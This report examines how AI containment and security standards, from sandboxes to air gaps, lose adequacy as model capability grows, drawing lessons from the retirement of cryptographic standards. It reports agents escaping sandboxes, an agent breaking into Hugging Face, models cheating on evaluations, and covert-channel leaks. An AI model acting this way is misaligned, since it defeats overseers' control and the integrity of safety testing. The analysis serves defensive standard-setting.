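# Keeping AI containment and security standards adequate as AI capability grows

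## What containment and security standards are for

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. AI security means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing, sabotaging or misusing the system. Designers of either kind of protection have to assume how skilled the opponent will be, and a written standard fixes that assumption. AI systems become more skilled every year, so the assumption goes out of date, which makes it difficult for developers, standards bodies and governments to keep the standards adequate.

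A thief's main target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses mainly on the weights of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability at the time. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they combine the results of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

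Unlike security standards, containment treats the AI system itself as the possible opponent. That system is usually an agent, a model that acts through software by running commands and editing files instead of only writing replies. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) assumes that a coding agent is hostile. The agent may have read a web page with malicious instructions planted in it, or it may have made a mistake, but the design of the barrier doesn't depend on the reason.

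Containment and security share most of their tools. A filter on outgoing network traffic stops both intruders and agents from copying data out. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of passwords and access keys. If these never enter the environment where the agent runs, no careless user, outside attacker or model that has found an unexpected route to its goal can extract them from it. The vocabulary also overlaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' safety policies, quotes a definition under which containment is largely information security, but also includes confining an agent when loss of control is the concern. One difference is that an intruder has to get in first, while an agent starts inside with access that its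 developer granted on purpose.

Containment also differs from supervision in that it does not depend on a person's attention. A supervisor can approve each of an agent's actions, but Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

### Why developers let unfinished models run code

Developers let untested models use computers partly because some training requires it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly put it through reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a piece of software, the scoring program has to run the repaired version to see whether it works. Code from a half-trained model therefore runs repeatedly, without anyone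 reading each attempt.

Containment is also needed for testing. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things its developer hopes it cannot, such as breaking into a computer. Testers have to let the model try these things, because asking it what it can do is not enough. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual arrangement. The testing program runs outside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for untrusted code, and sends in the commands that the model requests. Testers cannot easily predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue aims of its own. In 2025 the institute's main worry was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure, but it was already running evaluations that tested whether an agent could escape.

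A system that learns from a score has a particular reason to probe its surroundings, because exploiting flaws in them can raise the score. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) illustrates this with an imagined AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for points. The AI would treat a bug in the game like any other feature, and human players have already used such bugs to reach the highest score the game can store. If the software around the game also had flaws that led to a still higher score, the AI's search would continue into the host computer, even without any ill will. A test to find out whether a system is safe to test may therefore itself be unsafe.

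### Types of isolation

Isolation methods differ mainly in what the confined program still shares with everything outside. The key component is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Other programs request access to these through system calls.

A process sandbox is the lightest method. The program runs on the ordinary operating system, and the kernel blocks whatever a policy forbids. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that restricts files, network connections, system calls and communication between programs, and adds only about five milliseconds to a program's start time. The program still shares the kernel and hardware with its host. Anthropic points out that a sandbox has to limit both files and the network, because an agent with open network access can send out secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access can undo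 the network limits.

A container gives each application its own view of the operating system, so the application appears to have the machine to itself. But all containers on a machine share one kernel, as the *Application Container Security Guide* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) concludes that agents that execute code they have generated need stronger isolation, because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. One intermediate option is gVisor, a program that handles the container's system calls itself and exposes less of the real kernel, though it slows the container somewhat.

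A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, including the kernel, on hardware simulated by a program called the hypervisor. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) describes the hypervisor's main job as keeping virtual machines separate while they share a physical processor, memory and devices. To escape, an agent would have to defeat the hypervisor, which offers fewer ways to attack it than a full kernel does. Cloud companies run their customers' untrusted code in microVMs, a stripped-down form of virtual machine.

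Separate hardware removes the shared processor, memory and hypervisor. A dedicated computer on the office network still shares that network, and with it every service the network reaches. An air gap removes the connection. The Estonian security glossary entry AKIT's *air gap (2)* reproduces the standard American definition, under which two systems have no physical link and data crosses between them only by hand, under human control. People and storage media still pass from one side to the other. (Some vendors also speak of a "logical" air gap, which TechTarget describes as separation by encryption and access rights within one network. By the stricter definition that is no air gap.)

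This order is only approximate. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but finds it much harder to rank the process sandbox built into Apple's computers, because its place depends on the threat model, meaning who or what a measure must withstand. The ladder also mostly reflects how well each option protects the host machine. UK AISI grades isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host, and the network. This separation matters because an agent in a flawless virtual machine can still attack other systems if it has an open internet connection. Sandboxes also protect only when people turn them on. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in any sandbox.

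### Lampson's confinement problem

A contained program may leak information even if it can open only the files it needs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can deny the program every other file, but it must read the data it works on, and it might pass them to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong result, a leak generally leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to constrain any program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

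Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open, but others are harder to spot. The program can encode a few bits in the amount it bills for its use, since the owner receives a copy of the bill. It can also send a message by varying how hard it works the machine, which a second program can detect as changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted these routes into three classes: storage that one program writes and another reads; "legitimate" channels, like the bill, which exist for a proper purpose; and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Noise on a covert channel slows the message but doesn't stop it, because with suitable encoding, information gets through as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

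The one simple rule that would guarantee confinement is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. In the workable version, every program that the confined one calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The customer decides in advance what may go into each legitimate or covert channel, and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can limit the rate of leakage and accept what remains. Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

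According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. How much a slow leak matters depends on the size of the secret. At ten bits a second, a 128-bit key would leak in about thirteen seconds, but a terabyte of model weights would take some 25,000 years.

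### Early proposals to confine advanced AI

Lampson's untrusted program could do only what its author had built into it, but the people who first wrote about confining advanced AI had to allow for a program that might devise its own way out. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They assumed that it might be far more intelligent than its keepers and have flawed goals, and they found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow arrangement. In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel. Closing it would make the oracle useless, but if it stays open, a sufficiently persuasive answer might get a human reader to do something the oracle cannot do itself.

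Babcock and colleagues wanted containment that working developers might adopt for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. Besides confining the system, the container should keep it from altering its own test records, let researchers repeat a run exactly, and let them restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. An air gap does none of these three things. They then graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light measures are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones, such as confining the system to a few multiple-choice answers, severely hamper it. They thought light containment was all that was necessary or likely for the research of 2016, but doubted it would be enough for a system that had demonstrably improved itself.

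A year later, the same three researchers set out a threat model in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017). They assumed that an AI system would tend to preserve itself, copy itself and acquire resources, and argued that containers should be designed for this worst case even if the assumption proved false. The system might escape by hacking flawed software or by manipulating staff, depending on its skills. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, so they concluded that a container needs several dissimilar layers, and alarms that detect an escape attempt before it gets through them all.

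Their assumptions about the setting are now less accurate. They pictured a laboratory cut off from the internet, a few screened operators, and researchers who controlled everything the system learned. Today's models learn from enormous collections of public text, including security manuals, and agents work on ordinary users' machines with network access. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its developers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. Escape is also no longer hypothetical. In 2026 an OpenAI agent system got out of its sandbox and, as Prasakis recounts, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

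Babcock and colleagues called containment "not a long-term solution" but a tool for testing AI systems while researchers worked on making them trustworthy. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic. It collects opinions that nobody can confine a powerful AI indefinitely, along with a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof leaves open whether engineers can confine a particular system by restricting what it can reach, without predicting what it will do.

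### What a standard contains, and who writes it

A useful standard has four parts: a threat model, requirements that address it, a way to check compliance, and a date or event that prompts revision. NIST's guidance on virtual machines and containers illustrates these parts. Chandramouli identifies five basic functions of a hypervisor, lists the threats to each, and ties every recommendation to the function it protects. The document explicitly excludes some threats, including attackers with physical access to the machine, so it gives no assurance against them. The June 2018 text is a revision that added newer methods of giving virtual machines access to devices.

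Checking compliance often requires a separate document. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that one NIST publication sets out container security threats and countermeasures, and a companion specifies what a given countermeasure must satisfy. One requirement is that a person authorised to run applications in a container must have no access to the controls that confine it. An inspector can test this, whereas whether isolation is "adequate" would be a matter of opinion.

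The organizations that write standards have different powers. Congress has charged NIST with developing minimum requirements for federal information systems, but these cover national security systems only with the consent of the officials responsible for them. Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's guidance. *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the agency began a programme of standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST expects industry to lead the drafting and wants a strong American role in international bodies where national delegations negotiate common texts, such as the International Organization for Standardization. RAND has no authority to impose standards, but it has supplied a scale of security levels that developers and officials can both refer to.

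AI developers write standards for themselves. Anthropic's policy ties sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), to levels of model capability. Its ASL-2 security standard states a threat model by describing a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and backs this with specific requirements in six categories, from suppliers to offices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the more demanding ASL-3 standard contains mostly high-level outcomes and examples, and gave the policy half marks for precision. Specifying outcomes leaves engineers free to change their methods as attacks improve, but gives outside inspectors less to check. Legislators can make any of these voluntary standards mandatory, and can decide whether the company that wrote a standard may relax it.

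## Why protection weakens as AI systems improve

A barrier can become inadequate without changing, because its strength depends on who is trying to get through. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that developers use to run AI-written code. One relied on an isolation program with no published flaws, but they did not count this in its favour because they found no academic study or continuous public testing of the program. The lack of published flaws might only mean that few people had looked. If searching for flaws becomes easier, someone may find ones that were there all along, and the same code will protect its users less than before.

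Designers of barriers have usually assumed that flaws are hard to find, that an opponent will make few attempts and not coordinate them, and that a small configuration error will probably go unnoticed. These assumptions were reasonable for human intruders, who need training, wages and sleep, but more capable AI systems undermine all four. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that companies write down what their threat models assume about attackers' tools, skills and resources, and keep revising it.

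### Flaws become cheaper to find

Finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, has traditionally taken a specialist a lot of time. Many barriers relied on most attackers being unwilling to spend that time. In March 2026 UK AISI reported tests by the security company Irregular in which models' success rate on a tier of hard cyber tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%. Attackers can also improve a model cheaply. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which at most $36 of computing raised a hacking agent's score on a set of practice challenges by over 40% relative to its starting score.

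Once a model can do something, the price of having it done falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so it falls fastest when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

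These benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so applying the figure to hacking is an extrapolation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10-fold a year, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test. Even the slower rates matter. If the cost of searching for a flaw fell fivefold a year, a $10,000 search would cost $400 in two years, compared with $59 at 13-fold.

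### Attempts become numerous

Suppose each run of an agent independently has a chance p of getting past a barrier. The chance that all N runs fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np.

| Chance per run (p) | 100 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
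| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

A barrier that lets through one run in 10,000 will probably show no failures in a test of 100 runs, but over 10,000 runs it will more likely than not fail at least once. Ten thousand runs is a realistic number. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, starts about 1,000 runs to measure a single model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and developers who train a model to write software run its code far more often than that.

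The number of attempts is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Suppose each run has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of getting past a barrier. If the number of runs grew in step with capacity, from 10,000 to 46,000, the chance of at least one success would rise from 63% to 99%, with the same model and the same barrier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Most of them will never test a barrier, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that fully autonomous attackers could work continuously and on many targets at once, whereas the availability of skilled people limits attacks that need a human operator.

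Better models raise both the number of runs (N) and the chance that each run escapes (p), which can quickly weaken a layered barrier. Suppose a barrier has three independent layers, each of which lets through one run in 100. Together they let through one in a million, so 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance of producing an escape. If a better model gets past each layer one time in ten, the combined chance rises to one in 1,000, and an escape in 10,000 runs becomes nearly certain. Layers are still worth having because any one alone would do much worse, but a safety margin calculated for last year's model may be a poor guide to the risk from a newer one.

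### Real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but the outcomes of one model's runs against the same barrier are correlated. If the barrier has no flaw that the model can find, all the runs fail. METR found a similar pattern in ordinary tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

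For a given average p, this kind of dependence lowers the chance of at least one success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the barrier has a flaw within the model's reach, and that if it does, each run has a 1% chance of finding it. The average chance per run is still one in 10,000, but the chance of an escape over 10,000 runs falls from 63% to about 1%. But if the flaw does exist, about 100 runs will get through, whereas independent runs would typically have produced one or two successes. A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future, because a more capable model may be able to find a flaw that its predecessor never could.

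Coordination has the opposite effect. If agents can pass on what they have learned, later runs start from a better position. Suppose each run initially has a one in 100,000 chance of success. If that chance stays the same, 10,000 runs have roughly a 10% chance of at least one success. If it doubles after every 1,000 runs because the agents share their notes, the chance of at least one success exceeds 99.99%, although even the last runs each succeed only about one time in 200.

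Agents can also divide up a search. METR excludes easily divided tasks from its definition of a long task, giving the example of looking for needles in a haystack of ten million words. Searching a large body of code for a mistake can be just as easy to divide, so measurements of the longest task one agent can complete may understate what a group can do. Monitoring that examines each run separately may also miss a plan spread across many runs. METR has investigated how agents collaborated in the Hugging Face break-in.

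### Small configuration errors get noticed

Every complicated system has a few wrong settings, and many of them do no harm for years because nobody finds them. An agent trying to finish a task may examine its surroundings much more thoroughly than a human user would. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform, after taking some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not escape, but it worked all this out from details that the people who set up the sandbox had overlooked.

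Agents also use what they find. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. A month later, UK AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Benchmark work in 2026 also found that frontier models could escape poorly configured containers.

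### How fast capability is growing

UK AISI and METR summarise progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. To measure length, they time human experts on the tasks or estimate how long the experts would need. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take experts two hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI also used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. If the length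 of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in the two years between revisions of a standard.

These estimates came from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models easier to compare, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), UK AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, and the horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A developer that tests a barrier against a model with a low token limit may therefore greatly underestimate the opponent it will face.

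The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a 34-fold longer horizon doesn't make an escape 34 times as likely, and nobody has a formula for converting horizon length into the likelihood of escape.

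The tests are also becoming less able to measure the most capable models. UK AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

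UK AISI uses simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out longer attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of these in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had previously finished, in three of ten. The model started with access to the networks and nobody was defending them, so its performance against active defenders remains untested here. Still, the results show that a new version of the same model can be noticeably stronger, and a developer that reviews its containment only when it releases a model under a new name may miss the change.

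### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. UK AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities, and the institute has used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own platform. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against the idea that defences are already collapsing, but three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would not detect a theft of model weights or an agent's escape from a test.

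Defenders gain most when they search for flaws before the software goes into use. The owner has the source code, can choose how much to spend, and needs to fix each flaw only once to remove it for all future attackers. An attacker with an equally capable model then has to find a flaw that the owner's model missed.

The owner of a system has to find nearly all of its serious flaws. If there are 20 and the owner's model has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is only about 36%. An attacker may need just one of the flaws that were missed, and a better model may later be able to find it, so the owner has to repeat the search as models improve. Containment is also harder to check because the newest model is often the one inside the barrier. The developer then has to check the barrier with weaker models or rely on the untested model to report honestly on its own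 confinement.

Finding a flaw also achieves little until users install the fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a fix for an isolation program was typically available on the day a flaw was announced, provided researchers had coordinated the disclosure with the program's makers. Some sandbox products built on those programs adopted new versions at once, but at least one was more than 471 days behind.

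Developers can give defenders a short head start by restricting access to their strongest models. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An operator whose sandbox is 471 days behind on patches would remain exposed for at least eight months after comparable skill became freely available. Patch deadlines can shorten such delays, but they don't help with old systems whose makers no longer issue fixes, and better models make the remaining flaws in those systems easier to find.

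## How cryptographic standards are replaced as attacks improve

Cryptographers have planned the retirement of their standards for longer than anyone else in computer security. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, a string of bits needed to recover the original. An attacker can always try every possible key, so designers make the key long enough that the search is too expensive. Because computers become cheaper every year, any fixed length eventually becomes too short. Cryptographers have expected this since the 1970s and can estimate when it will happen, which designers of most other barriers cannot do.

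### From DES to AES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a review due every five years. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys, and a searcher finds the right one after 2^55 attempts on average. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, noted that despite many years of research nobody had published a substantially faster attack than this search. The safety of DES therefore depended mainly on the price of a machine that could try the keys. They list four estimates:

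| Year | Machine | Cost | Expected search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Proposed design | $20 million | 12 hours |
| 1980 | Corrected estimate for that design | $50 million | 2 days |
| 1993 | Detailed design by Michael Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| 1998 | Working machine | $130,000 | 112 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, built the 1998 machine to show that DES was no longer safe. The EFF put the project's cost, including design work, at under $250,000. That July the machine found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, half the expected time. A year earlier, volunteers had found a DES key in about four months without special hardware, by dividing the search among computers on the internet. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that 3,500 ordinary PCs could have done the same work in that time. They concluded that a proper security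 analysis has to track the internet's total computing power.

NIST had started looking for a successor to DES in January 1997, before either key search succeeded. It invited cryptographers from around the world to submit ciphers and to attack each other's entries. In 2001 it adopted the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

Replacing DES took much longer than choosing its successor, AES. NIST withdrew the original cipher in 2005, seven years after EFF's demonstration. By then many organisations had moved to Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, so they could keep much of their existing equipment. Triple DES also kept DES's short 64-bit blocks, which researchers showed in 2016 could expose data in long web sessions. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) set the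 end of 2023 as the last date for encrypting with Triple DES, 22 years after AES became available.

### SHA-1 and the value of a theoretical warning

A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short string, called its fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If someone can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), they can get one signed and attach the signature to the other.

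The hash function SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. An attack that works on any hash function can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint, in about 2^(x/2) operations when fingerprints are x bits long, or about 2^80 for SHA-1. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Nobody had the computing power to try it at the time. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first actual collision, a pair of different PDF documents, after about 2^63 operations.

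NIST acted on the theoretical result in 2006, when it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Agencies that met the later deadline had stopped three years before the collision appeared. Other uses of SHA-1 continued, and in 2022 NIST announced that these should end by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first serious warning.

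### Calculating how long a key will last

Lenstra and Verheul wanted to replace rules of thumb with an explicit calculation. They complained that it was often hard to tell what existing recommendations were based on, apart from marketability. They start from a level of protection that was adequate at a known date and estimate how much more computing an attacker can afford in later years.

They took DES as adequate for commercial use in 1982. By default they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so it cancels out one doubling of the attacker's resources. Cheaper hardware therefore uses up 2/3 of a bit a year and larger budgets another 1/10, which makes 23/30 of a bit in total:

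key length in bits = 56 + 23/30 × (year − 1982)

For 2026 the formula gives 56 + 23/30 × 44 = 89.7, or about 90 bits. For 1998 it gives about 68, so DES was already 12 bits too short when EFF built its machine. Searching for a DES key took about 5,000 times less work than the formula's minimum for that year.

The required key length depends on the assumptions, which Lenstra and Verheul invited readers to change. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, 82 bits would be enough in 2026, but if it doubled every year, the key would need 104. Official minimums are higher than these. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 112 bits for NIST up to 2030 and 128 bits for the French and German security agencies. On the formula's default assumptions, 112 bits would be enough until 2055. NIST's minimum is 22 bits above the formula's default result for 2026, which multiplies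 the attacker's work by about four million while adding very little work for the user.

The calculation is harder for public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. Mathematicians have found much faster ways to do this than trying every prime, so RSA needs longer keys than symmetric encryption does. Giry's table pairs 2,048-bit RSA keys with 112-bit symmetric keys. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that improved algorithms had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware over the previous 25 years, and assumed this would continue.

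Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method with shorter keys, had no such record of steady progress to extrapolate. Lenstra and Verheul therefore gave two recommended key lengths, one assuming no progress by attackers and the other assuming progress at the rate seen for RSA. They also feared that any new insight into elliptic curves might be fatal to the method. In the 1980s, a new type of attack had suddenly broken a popular family of ciphers based on the "knapsack" problem. Lenstra and Verheul's formula can allow for gradual improvement in attacks but cannot predict such a discovery.

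### Status labels and dated schedules

NIST publishes a status for each method and key length, often with a date on which it will change. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces the definitions:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Nobody knows of a weakness that makes the method insecure |
| Deprecated | Users may continue if they accept the risk, sometimes with restrictions |
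| Disallowed | Users may not apply the method to protect data |
| Legacy use | Users may apply the method only to data that it already protects |

A standard can disallow an algorithm for one operation and still allow it for another. Barker and Roginsky disallowed encryption with Triple DES after 2023 but kept decryption as a legacy use, because otherwise organisations could not read their own archives. The IBM Crypto Education Community (2025) describes a draft revision that would similarly let users check existing signatures made with DSA, an old signature method, but not create new ones.

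Deprecation gives buyers time to act. An agency that knows a method will be disallowed in five years can avoid buying equipment that depends on it and replace old equipment as it wears out. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to follow the dates, since federal buyers require cryptographic products to pass an official test, FIPS 140. The process is still slow. In conference slides, NIST staff members Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) explained why methods with 80-bit strength, which take about 2^80 operations to break, were no longer sufficient. NIST had first announced the transition in 2005, and another major change was still due at the end of 2015.

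NIST's schedule helped against attacks that NIST could not have foreseen. It rated 1,024-bit RSA at about 80 bits of strength and disallowed it for new signatures after 2013. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Organisations that followed the schedule had stopped signing with these keys almost 13 years earlier, so the findings mainly threaten those that did not.

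### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one that large, but estimates of the size needed have fallen quickly. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that experts once thought breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take tens of millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The estimate later fell to a million, then to 100,000 by February 2026, and most recently to 10,000.

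Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Users need to adopt it before quantum computers can break current encryption, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

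NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) report its main dates. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the rule for national security purchases and explains that an executive order earlier that year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

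| Date | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods | Otto |
| 2030 | Federal milestone for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key | EconoTimes |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes | Ivezic |
| 2031 | Federal milestone for digital signatures | EconoTimes |
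| After 2035 | NIST disallows public-key methods that quantum computers could break | EconoTimes |

These dates began to look outdated within six weeks. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for faster upgrades. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, endorsed this advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

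Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

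Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer whose analysis Tsai quotes, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He also thinks the attack needs no quantum computer. If he is right, this is the kind of discovery that Lenstra and Verheul feared. Giry's table equates a 256-bit curve with a 128-bit symmetric key, which is 38 bits more than Lenstra and Verheul's formula requires for 2026, and that margin would not have been enough.

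Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST promised on 3 December to publish a more aggressive deprecation timeline soon. He criticises the lack of information from NIST, because organisations that don't know what is weak may rush their upgrades. A hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The companies' secrecy makes it harder for users to decide which systems to move first, though it also denies attackers a starting point.

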